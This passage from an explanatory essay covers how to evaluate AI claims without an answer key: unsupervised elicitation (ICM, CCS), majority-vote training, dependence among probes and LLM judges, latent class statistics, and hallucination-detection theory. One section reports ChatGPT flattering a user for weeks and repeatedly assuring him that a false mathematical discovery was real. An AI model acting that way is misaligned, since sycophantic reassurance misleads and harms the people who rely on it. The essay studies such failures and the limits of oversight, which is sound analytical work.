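3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label four statements true or false. Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4, which leaves four ways. Two of them are mixed, for example calling honesty and test-hacking harmless, and a model would find it hard to infer one half of such a set from the other. The remaining two each follow a single principle: one calls honesty and correct code harmless, and the other is its exact reverse. Coherence can't distinguish between these two, and only the understanding of the word "harmless" that the model gained in training favours the first.

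Nobody can try every set of labels for thousands of examples, so ICM builds a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to eight examples and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, with a strong preference for those that logical rules connect to examples that already have labels.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others, and repair any contradictions that result.
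4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the change only with probability e^(Δ/T), where T is a number that shrinks during the search.
5. Return to step 2.

The fourth step lets the search escape early mistakes. A change that lowers the score by 10 has a 37% chance of being kept at the start, but only about 0.04% after 1,000 steps. The search can also go back to an example and change its label.

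Wen and colleagues repair contradictions directly because the penalty in the score left many of them in place, probably because it was too small. They start with α at 50, so the score drops by 5.9 points if the probability of a single label falls from 0.9 to 0.8, whereas one contradictory pair lowers it by only two.

### Results against human labels

To test the labels, Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 base models on them and measured accuracy on new examples. The four tasks were recognising true answers in TruthfulQA, recognising correct solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, choosing the better of two replies in Alpaca, and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. For comparison, they trained the same models on other labels and ran CCS, for which they reported the result from the best layer and the better of the two readings.

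| Accuracy (%) | CCS probe | Trained on GPT-4o's majority votes | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on human-supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (answer key) |
| GSM8K solutions | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (answer key) |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowd workers) |
| Blog authors | not tested | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 (answer key) |

ICM came within about one percentage point of the answer key on all three tasks that had one. It beat the crowd workers on Alpaca, where each training example had only one annotator. On the blog posts, five people who tried the task were right about 60% of the time.

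The TruthfulQA result bears on Levinstein and Herrmann's worry. The questions concern myths, so labels that tracked popular belief would often be wrong, yet the ICM labels were nearly as useful as the answer key. When Llama 3 70B is prompted to judge whether a claim is true, the concept that fits best seems to be close to truth. The benchmark is public, so some of the answers could have been in the training data, but the base model scored only about 60% without any labels.

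Mutual predictability accounted for most of ICM's performance. Without the logical rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, though on Alpaca the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label. In another test, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given these labels as examples in the prompt did substantially worse than models given ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM's mistakes also follow a pattern that fits that understanding, and checking coherence again with the same model would probably miss them.

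ICM can find only a concept that is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues made up a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked for the better poem without stating that rule. ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the poems contradicts an ordinary judgment of quality, so a model can label them coherently by quality and still miss the rule about the sun.

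### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Standard benchmarks may be unusually favourable to such methods. Truth is often the most prominent difference between the examples, about half of the claims are true, and every claim has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each of these advantages in turn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, principal component analysis, probes trained on easy questions with known answers, and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. In the substitute, a model labels the examples, then relabels them over several rounds with its previous labels in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues report that this method was about as accurate as ICM in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Shrivastava,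 Qi and colleagues).

To make something other than truth prominent, Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a professor had reached one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense lowered it by less than two. They suggest that a model represents agreement with an expert more prominently than punctuation or grammar.

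Political statements were harder still. Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with versions of its labels in which accuracy and political leaning were unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. A user who saw only the labels would have found them consistent, with no sign that they followed political leaning more closely than accuracy.

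Unbalanced training data didn't always hurt performance. If all the training claims are false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so subtracting each group's average should remove information about both truth and the final word. Yet CCS and principal component analysis did at least as well as on balanced data when every training solution to the GSM8K problems was wrong, and significantly worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected the second result but were surprised by the first. A user without an answer key doesn't know how many of her claims are true, so she can't tell which case she is in.

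For questions with no factual answer, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about how things should be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to the political claims. They measured this as follows, where V is the variance of the scores and μ their average, on mathematics (M) or politics (P):

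relative confidence = ½V(M) / (½V(M) + ½V(P) + ¼(μ(M) − μ(P))²)

Relative confidence is 1 if every political claim gets the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores look alike. With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of those that did not use answers to the target questions reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores are about four fifths as spread out as the mathematical ones. The relabelling method was good at mathematics but nearly as confident about politics. CCS failed because it gave the two kinds of text different scores, so it had partly learned to tell mathematics from politics.

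These results suggest that the claim about the bias check could get as confident a score as a sum does, even if the user's model never received a record of the check.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to steer these methods back towards truth. One combined the CCS loss with ordinary training on easy claims with known answers, about which of two numbers is larger. The easy claims should teach the probe to ignore features unrelated to truth, while the unlabelled claims keep it relevant to the harder task.

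The other was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some would have found truth. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, reversing the scores of any probe that agreed with the rest on fewer than half of the examples. In another version, they gave the most weight to the probes that did best on the easy claims.

Each remedy sometimes helped. On LIAR, combinations of principal components were the only unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods whose labels matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. But neither remedy worked reliably across the tests, and neither did an earlier proposal, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar activations and subtracts a separate average for each group. When Canavan and colleagues applied it to the problems with the professor's remark, accuracy barely improved.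 Combining probes by consensus also has a weakness, because all of the probes read the activations of one model and their agreement is therefore not independent evidence.

They warn that such failures can go unnoticed. People most need these methods when they have no answer key, and without one they cannot tell that a method has labelled the wrong thing.

### Training on majority votes

Coherence can also serve as a training signal. In test-time reinforcement learning, a technique from 2025, a model answers a question many times, its most common answer is treated as correct in place of a known answer, and training makes responses that match it more likely. If this succeeds completely, the model gives its original majority answer every time.

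Training raises accuracy on a question only if the model's most common answer was right. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 45% of its samples and its most common wrong answer in 30%. Training raises its accuracy on that question from 45% to 100%. If the two shares are reversed, accuracy falls from 30% to zero. Across many questions, accuracy ends up equal to the share of questions on which the most common answer was right, apart from anything the model learns on one question that helps it with another. GPT-4.1's most common answers were right on 48% of the graduate-level science questions, so its accuracy there would settle at about 48%.

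The training also makes the remaining errors harder to detect. On the question with the wrong majority, the model made the error less than half of the time before training, and the disagreement among its samples could have warned the user. After training, all the samples agree on the wrong answer, so the semantic entropy and the lower bound on the error that Valentin and colleagues derived from disagreement are both zero.

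Wen and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on labels from GPT-4o, which labelled each training example ten times, with the majority answer used as the label. The resulting models scored far above the untrained ones, but they trailed models trained on the answer key by 3 points on mathematics and by 10 on TruthfulQA. A majority vote would probably help least with myths like those in TruthfulQA, because models tend to repeat them in every sample. The gap doesn't prove this, since GPT-4o had different training and received different prompts.

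Other researchers have trained models, mostly Qwen models on mathematics and code, to lower the entropy of their own answers. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models improved on benchmarks even when the rewards were random, because the test material had leaked into their training data. So a gain on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the entropy training.

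### Judges that learn from coherence

Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, a judge that scores its replies. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant the same way from high-quality human labels. A separate reward model based on Claude 4 Opus rated the two assistants about equally on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. (An earlier account, Wen, Ankner and colleagues' *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an assistant built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.) These ratings measure how well the replies match another model's judgment, not whether they are correct.

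RewardBench tested the reward models themselves on questions with known preferences. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but on average lost to one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. Coherence can bring out a concept a model has already learned, but on these parts the human labels seem to have supplied something the model lacked.

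Some judges described as learning from coherence are trained with scores based on verified answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, train a language model to break its verdict into weighted criteria. When the model judged "Norway" as the answer to where the 1948 Winter Olympics took place, it gave 60% of the weight to factual grounding, identified the correct location as St. Moritz, Switzerland, and scored the answer 1 out of 10. The target score for each training answer comes from its similarity to a human-verified reference answer, so the training signal is a rough form of ground truth, although Yang and colleagues describe it as "weak supervision from semantic consistency".

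A judge trained on targets taken from agreement between a model's samples would instead learn how typical an answer is of that model. It would be useful where the typical answer is right, but where the samples share an error, training would teach it to give that error a high score. Yang and colleagues average several scores from their judge to reduce random variation. Here, averaging would only make the error's high score more consistent.

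## Whether several checks count as independent evidence

Averaging several scores from one judge does not remove an error that all the scores share. The user with the synthetic dataset has the same problem. She gave her model all seven VECTOR7 probes, and every reply passed. How much more evidence seven passes provide than one depends on whether a false claim that passes one probe is likely to pass the others.

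### What a pass is worth

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is the probability of that result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim was true before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it. In Arana and colleagues' experiment, five unanimous samples raised the odds by a factor of about 2.3, so their likelihood ratio was about 2.3. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally common among true and false claims, so it is no evidence either way.

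Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the seven probes passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. A fail has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, so one fail outweighs one pass. If the probes are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply, and seven passes multiply the odds that a claim is true by 3⁷, or 2,187. A claim that began with a 50% chance of being true then has a 99.95% chance.

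Now suppose that all seven probes depend on one fact about the model, whether it will keep asserting and elaborating the claim whatever the user asks. It does this for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These claims pass every probe, and all others fail every probe. Each probe has the same pass rates as before, but seven passes raise the odds only by a factor of 3, because a claim that passes the first probe is certain to pass the other six. The claim is then 75% likely to be true.

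Real probes probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the model is committed to eight-ninths of true claims and two-ninths of false ones, and that a claim it is not committed to passes any given probe 10% of the time by luck. Each probe again passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

| Passes in a row | Independent probes | One shared source | One shared source, with some luck |
|---|---|---|---|
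| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 3.99 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 3 | 4.00 |

The ratio in the last column cannot rise above 4, because the model is committed to true claims four times as often as to false ones. More probes can make the user surer that the model is committed to the claim, but even certainty about that would not show that the claim is true. When checks may depend on one another, she has to calculate the likelihood ratio of each new pass using only the claims that passed the earlier checks. Here, the second pass multiplies the odds by 1.29 and the third by 1.03.

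### Seven purposes, one model

Khan and Prithula describe their probes as independent "by design in a functional sense", because each probe tests the claim in a different way and no result logically determines another. A claim could therefore, in principle, show any of 128 patterns of passes and fails. They add that the probes may still be correlated in practice. For example, a model that gives no procedural detail may be more likely to fail the task probe.

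Probes with different purposes can still repeat the same mistake. Someone who misremembers a friend's address can draw a map to the house, name the nearest station and estimate the length of the walk. He could do well on one task and badly on another, but all three answers will be for the wrong house.

VECTOR7's strength score is a share of passes, so it does not multiply ratios to reach a factor of 2,187. Its coverage threshold, however, is based on the assumption that five decisive results test a claim more thoroughly than two, which is true only if the other three add information that the first two did not.

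Checks can fail to be independent in two ways. If the user asks everything in one conversation, the model writes each reply with the earlier ones in its context, so one answer can shape the next. Putting each probe in a new conversation prevents this, but the same trained network still answers all of them, so any mistake it learned in training will persist. New conversations also create a problem for the bias check. If the model really ran the check, the record is in the original conversation, and a model without that record would fail to describe it.

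*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which has a model repeat each small step of a task and takes a vote, assumes that runs with different random seeds err independently, so that if one run is wrong with probability p, two runs are both wrong with probability p². Separate samples are independent for a fixed question, but not across questions, because some questions are harder for the model than others. If a model always fails on 10% of questions and never on the rest, p is 10% on average, but two runs both fail on 10% of questions, not 1%. A user who has asked one question does not know whether it is one the model always gets wrong.

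### Error rates without an answer key

The pass rates of 90% and 30% were invented. A researcher would normally measure real ones by running the probes on claims with known answers. Doctors and vets often lack known answers too, because the definitive test for a disease can be invasive, risky or expensive. Statisticians therefore treat the patient's true condition as a *latent class*, a category that nobody observes directly, and infer each test's error rates from how often the tests agree. S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter published the best-known version for diagnostic tests in 1980. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a related method in 1979 for estimating the error rates of people who label the same items.

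For probes, let π be the share of claims that are true. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rates at which two probes pass true claims, and b₁ and b₂ the rates at which they pass false ones. If the probes are conditionally independent, then

P(both pass) = π a₁a₂ + (1 − π) b₁b₂

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses the same formula for blood tests, with infection in place of truth. Every pattern of results gives a similar equation. With k yes-or-no tests there are 2ᵏ patterns, but their frequencies add up to 1, so only 2ᵏ − 1 of the equations give separate information. The unknowns are two pass rates for each test and the share π, for a total of 2k + 1.

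| Tests | Frequencies to observe | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 127 | 15 |

Estimating error rates without ground truth takes at least three tests in a single population. Hui and Walter needed only two because they gave them to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. This yields six frequencies for six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences), provided that each test works equally well in both populations. A researcher could try the same with claims about two subjects, but a probe may well work better on one subject than the other.

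Agreement between probes reveals accuracy because probes that respond to truth agree more often than unrelated probes do. If half the claims are true, a probe that passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones passes 60% overall. Two unrelated probes with that pass rate would both pass 36% of claims. Two such probes that are related only because both respond to truth would both pass 45%. The excess of 0.09 equals π(1 − π)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂), where π is the share of claims that are true, and a and b are the rates at which each probe passes true and false claims. The excess therefore grows with how well each probe separates true claims from false ones. Three probes form three pairs, and comparing their excesses shows how well each probe separates the claims relative to the others.

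Dawid and Skene's method works by repeated correction:

1. Take the majority label for each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each labeller's error rates by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
3. Recompute how probable each answer is, giving more weight to labellers who seem to make fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

All these methods need many items. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a test for tuberculosis in cattle, estimates that 50,000 samples would determine a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points. The number needed for probes would depend on their error rates and on how many claims are false. A single claim with seven results provides no frequencies, so the user would have to use estimates from a study of many similar claims.

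### Two assumptions the data cannot check

Suppose again that half the claims are true and that three probes each pass 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Any one probe will pass 60% of claims, any two will both pass 45%, and all three will pass 37.8%. These figures would be the same if the probes instead passed 30% of true claims and 90% of false ones. In general, swapping "true" and "false" throughout a solution gives a second one that fits the results equally well.

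Statisticians choose the solution in which the tests do better than chance. That is reasonable for a blood test, because biologists know why an infection produces antibodies, but it is less safe for a language model. On unanswerable questions, GPT-4o rated its fabrications as more likely to be true than its admissions of ignorance in about two thirds of pairs. Probes that reward detail and confidence could also score fabrications higher.

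The other assumption is conditional independence, which *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists among the requirements of Hui and Walter's method. With three tests there are seven equations for seven unknowns, so no equation is left over to check this assumption. With more tests, some equations are left over, and statisticians have built models that allow for dependence. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of tests for a bacterium in pigs, cautions that the estimates then depend to some extent on which model the analyst chooses.

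A statistical model can fit the probe results perfectly and still mislead. In the example with some luck, the seven probes are independent once we know whether the model is committed to the claim. A latent class model with two classes therefore fits all 127 frequencies exactly, but its classes are "committed" and "not committed". An analyst who took them for "true" and "false" would conclude that 56% of the claims are true, when 50% are. She would also conclude that each probe passes every true claim and only 10% of false ones, which would give seven passes a likelihood ratio of ten million, when the real ratio is 4. CCS can go wrong in the same way if it finds a feature other than truth that obeys its consistency rule.

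### How often different models make the same mistake

Consulting a second model avoids the problem of relying on a single trained network, as long as the two models do not share their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures.

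Accurate models also agree more simply because they are right more often. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree on 70% of questions and independent models of the same accuracy would agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.25. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

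Similarity also affects models that act as judges. In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the same questions in multiple-choice form, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Newer models share errors as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better reply in each of 400 pairs with known preferences. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If each is 92% accurate, then when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 62% of the time, rather than 8%. Two wrong judges always agree when there are only two replies to choose from, so a second judge's agreement multiplies the odds that the verdict is right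 by about 1.6, compared with 11.5 for an independent judge.

Hossain and colleagues summarise such dependence as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with ρ = 0.56 count as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had ρ = 0.21 and counted as 3.5. The researchers caution that this number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Frontier and small models had nearly unrelated errors (a correlation of 0.07), so combining six frontier judges with five small ones raised the effective number to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges, because the small models were less accurate.

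In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli tested conditional independence directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of the nine judges would be about 94% accurate if they erred independently, allowing for the fact that some items are harder than others. The actual majority vote was 72% accurate, practically the same as the best single judge.

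In Kohli's test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. A single judge was right about two thirds of the time, so the agreement of the other eight raised the odds of a correct verdict from about 2 to 1 to 10 to 1, a factor of about five. Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent voting, even when Kohli gave it the answer key. He drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible readings.

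### Why the figures differ

These rates look far higher than the 9.6% overlap in consistently wrong answers that Tan and colleagues found between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the difference lies in what the researchers counted. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions, and each gets 20 wrong. They are both wrong on ten, and on six of those they give the same wrong answer. A repeats all its errors in every sample, while B does so on only two of the six shared ones. The same results then yield four different rates:

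| What one counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Matching answers among questions that both get wrong | 6/10 = 60% |
| Matching answers among A's errors | 6/20 = 30% |
| Matching wrong answers among questions that at least one gets wrong | 6/30 = 20% |
| A's errors that B also repeats in every sample | 2/20 = 10% |

Kim, Garg and colleagues use the first rate, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the third, and Tan and colleagues use the last. A user who asks B to check an answer from A needs the second. B gives the same answer as A in 30% of the cases where A is wrong and in 87.5% (70 of 80) of the cases where A is right, so B's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.875/0.30, or 2.9. If the models erred independently and each question had three equally likely wrong options, the ratio would be 12.

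The form of the questions matters too. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which have countless possible wrong answers, while the leaderboards used multiple-choice questions with few options. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve the same problems and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 competition math problems, but it happened 14% of the time on ten-option questions about many subjects.

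Liu derives the rate from two quantities, the probability that all four models are wrong and the probability s that a wrong model picks the most popular wrong answer:

P(all four agree on a wrong answer) = s⁴ × P(all four are wrong)

If all four are wrong on 20% of questions, the rate is 1.25% when s is 0.5 and 13% when s is 0.9. Liu attributes the high figure to the ten options, which make wrong answers match. But wrong answers should match more often on the science questions, which have four options, and the rate there was only 3%. The models' majority answers were right on 37% of the science questions and 46% of the ten-option ones. These scores are low for models of this strength and may indicate a problem with the set-up, so the contrast with mathematics is more credible than the exact percentages.

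On mathematics, agreement between models identified correct answers more often than agreement among one model's repeated samples. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems, then chose an answer either by majority vote of the 12 or by the preference of a four-model panel. The majority vote was right on 11 problems and the panel on 17, the most that any method of choosing among those solutions could have achieved.

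Models of similar ability share more errors, but Tan and colleagues compared a mid-sized model with one five times larger. How often models share errors also depends on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

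Models sometimes share an answer that is marked wrong only because the test is mistaken. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six more. In these cases, agreement among independent sources exposed a mistake in the supposed ground truth.

### Three weeks in one conversation

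In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT about pi and then suggested that numbers might change over time. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how the chatbot praised the idea, helped him turn it into a theory and told him that it had broken modern cryptography. Brooks spent some 300 hours on the conversations. He had doubts from the start and repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and each time ChatGPT told him that he was not. A week in, he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it assured him that the discovery was real.

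A stability probe would have passed the claim every time. But the replies all came from one model with the earlier praise in its context, and it would probably have kept reassuring him whether or not the theory was sound. Each new reassurance therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and any number of them together would hardly have changed the odds that it was sound.

Brooks also consulted a second model, Google's Gemini. At first it replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable. On 24 May he started a new chat and described the case neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that such a discovery was real at "approaching 0%". Both replies came from Gemini, so a change of model cannot explain the difference. Milton reports that Brooks realised his earlier prompts had been leading.

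For half an hour he copied the chatbots' messages back and forth until ChatGPT admitted that the theory was false. ChatGPT had Gemini's arguments in its context by then, so the admission was no more independent than the earlier reassurances and adds little to Gemini's verdict.

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have strayed into absurdity, according to Longreads' summary of a New York Times report on the case (2025). When Stanford researchers replayed parts of real conversations of this kind with newer models, every model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but none avoided it entirely.

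Models react differently to a long conversation history. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation, cut off at three lengths. As the history grew, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond less safely, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more inclined to intervene. A late reply therefore depends on how the model reacts to the history as well as on what it has learned about the claim, so a user can get a more independent second opinion by leaving the history out.

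## What a small amount of ground truth adds

Estimating error rates from agreement alone leaves a second solution, in which "true" and "false" are swapped. A few claims with known answers can show which solution is right. The number needed depends on how tightly coherence links the claims, and computer scientists can calculate it exactly in one case.

### Sums on strings of bits

Suppose a program takes a string of n bits and is supposed to return 0 if the number of ones at certain positions is even and 1 if it is odd. Mathematicians call such a function *linear*. There are 2ⁿ linear functions, one for each choice of positions. If we add strings bit by bit without carrying, so that 110 + 011 = 101, then every linear function f satisfies f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

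Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, turned this rule into what is now the Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test:

1. Choose two strings, x and y, at random.
2. Run the program on x, on y and on x + y.
3. Accept if the first two answers add up to the third.

The test needs no answer key, and a program can pass it perfectly while computing the wrong function. Here the program should add the first two bits but adds the last two:

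| Input | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 101, the sum of the two | 1 | 1 |

In both columns the first two entries add up to the third, and the same will happen for any other pair of strings.

O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that a program that passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. After 300 passes in a row, we can be fairly sure that the program matches a linear function on at least 99% of inputs, because a program further from linear would pass 300 times with probability below 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. O'Donnell notes that the result does not show which of the 2ⁿ linear functions the program matches.

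A few known answers are enough to supply the missing information, because any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one position is included in only one function's sum. Flipping the bit there changes that function's answer but not the other's, so the inputs form pairs in which the functions agree on one input and disagree on the other. A random input with a known answer therefore shows that a wrong linear function is wrong half of the time. The chance that a wrong function matches k such answers is 2⁻ᵏ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten answers, however long the strings are.

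Together, the linearity test and ten right answers on random inputs show that the program is very probably right on about 99% of inputs, nearly all of which nobody has checked. Ten right answers alone would leave room for a good deal of error, since a program that is wrong on a quarter of all inputs gets ten random ones right about 6% of the time. The linearity test alone can't tell the right linear function from a wrong one. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) recommends the same order, first rejecting any function that is not close to linear and then testing whether it is one of interest.

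Coherence can then repair the remaining errors. The program's answer for x can be replaced with f(y) + f(x + y), where y is chosen at random. Each of the two strings is random on its own, so each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the sum is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, even if the program's direct answer for x is wrong. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes the two procedures as a pair, since a program that passes the test can then be corrected. Without the known answers, though, correction would only bring the program closer to whichever linear function it already resembles.

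### Choosing the known answers

The known answers determine so much in this case because the rule links every input to every other and because rival functions differ so widely. Sets of claims vary in both respects. Wen and colleagues give two principled ways of labelling four statements about honesty and unit tests, and one is the exact reverse of the other, so a single known label rules out one of them. The CCS loss links a statement only to its own negation, so under that rule alone a known answer to one question does not determine the answers to the other 999.

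Random fact-checks can easily miss a rival set of labels that differs from the truth on only a few claims. On the versions of LIAR in which accuracy and political leaning are unrelated, labels that follow leaning are wrong about half the time, so ten random fact-checks would almost certainly expose them. Labels that follow popular belief are wrong only about myths. If 5% of the claims are myths, these labels pass ten random checks 60% of the time. An examiner who suspects that a model repeats popular beliefs should therefore check it on known myths, where one answer is more informative than ten answers about random claims.

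The same applies to the user with the synthetic dataset. She could look up ten of the model's general statements about bias testing in a textbook and find them all correct, but they would be correct even if the bias test never took place. She needs a detail that depends on whether the test took place, such as a result file with the right date.

### Why true examples are not enough

Known answers can also be used to train a detector, and it matters whether they include errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a game. A detector has an infinite list of possible "worlds", one of which is the actual world. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it. An adversary shows the detector statements that are true in the actual world, one at a time and in any order, but must eventually show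 each one. The detector can check whether a statement belongs to any given world on the list, and whether the model would assert it. After each example, it decides whether the model asserts anything false. It succeeds if all its decisions are correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if a learner could eventually identify the actual world from the same examples. One half of the proof is simple, because a learner who has identified the world can check the model's statements against it. For the other half, they run the detector on each world as if its statements were a model's output. The examples rule out every world that lacks some true statement, the detector rules out every world that contains a false one, and only the actual world remains. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists allow such identification,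 and only a few do.

Detection is difficult because true examples can never rule out a world that contains all the truths and something more. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1 only the first is true, in world 2 only the first two, and so on, and in one further world all of them are true. The model asserts every statement. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly until it concludes that the model hallucinates, which it eventually must, because this could be world 1. The adversary then does the same with statement 2, statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never errs, but the detector has wrongly concluded infinitely many times that the model hallucinates.

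Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with a different list, in which world i consists of the multiples of i. They state that no detector can succeed on it, which is a mistake, though it does not affect the theorem. A learner can identify the world from the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, which eventually settles on i. If the true numbers are the even ones, the divisor reaches 2 by the time 2 itself appears.

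In a second version of the game, every statement eventually appears with a label, true or false. The detector only has to report a hallucination once the model asserts something labelled false. This works for every list, because any falsehood the model asserts will eventually appear with its label. True examples alone also work if they include denials. For example, a detector given the true statement "AES-CTR is not secure when nonces repeat" can mark the opposite as false.

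Several features of the game limit what it implies for real detectors. The verdict is about the model as a whole, so it doesn't help judge a single claim. The right verdict is also already known, since every current language model sometimes asserts falsehoods. The theorem rules out a detector guaranteed to work for even the worst possible order of examples, but it allows one that is usually right, such as semantic entropy on questions where errors vary. The positive result assumes correct labels for every statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it still works when some are wrong.

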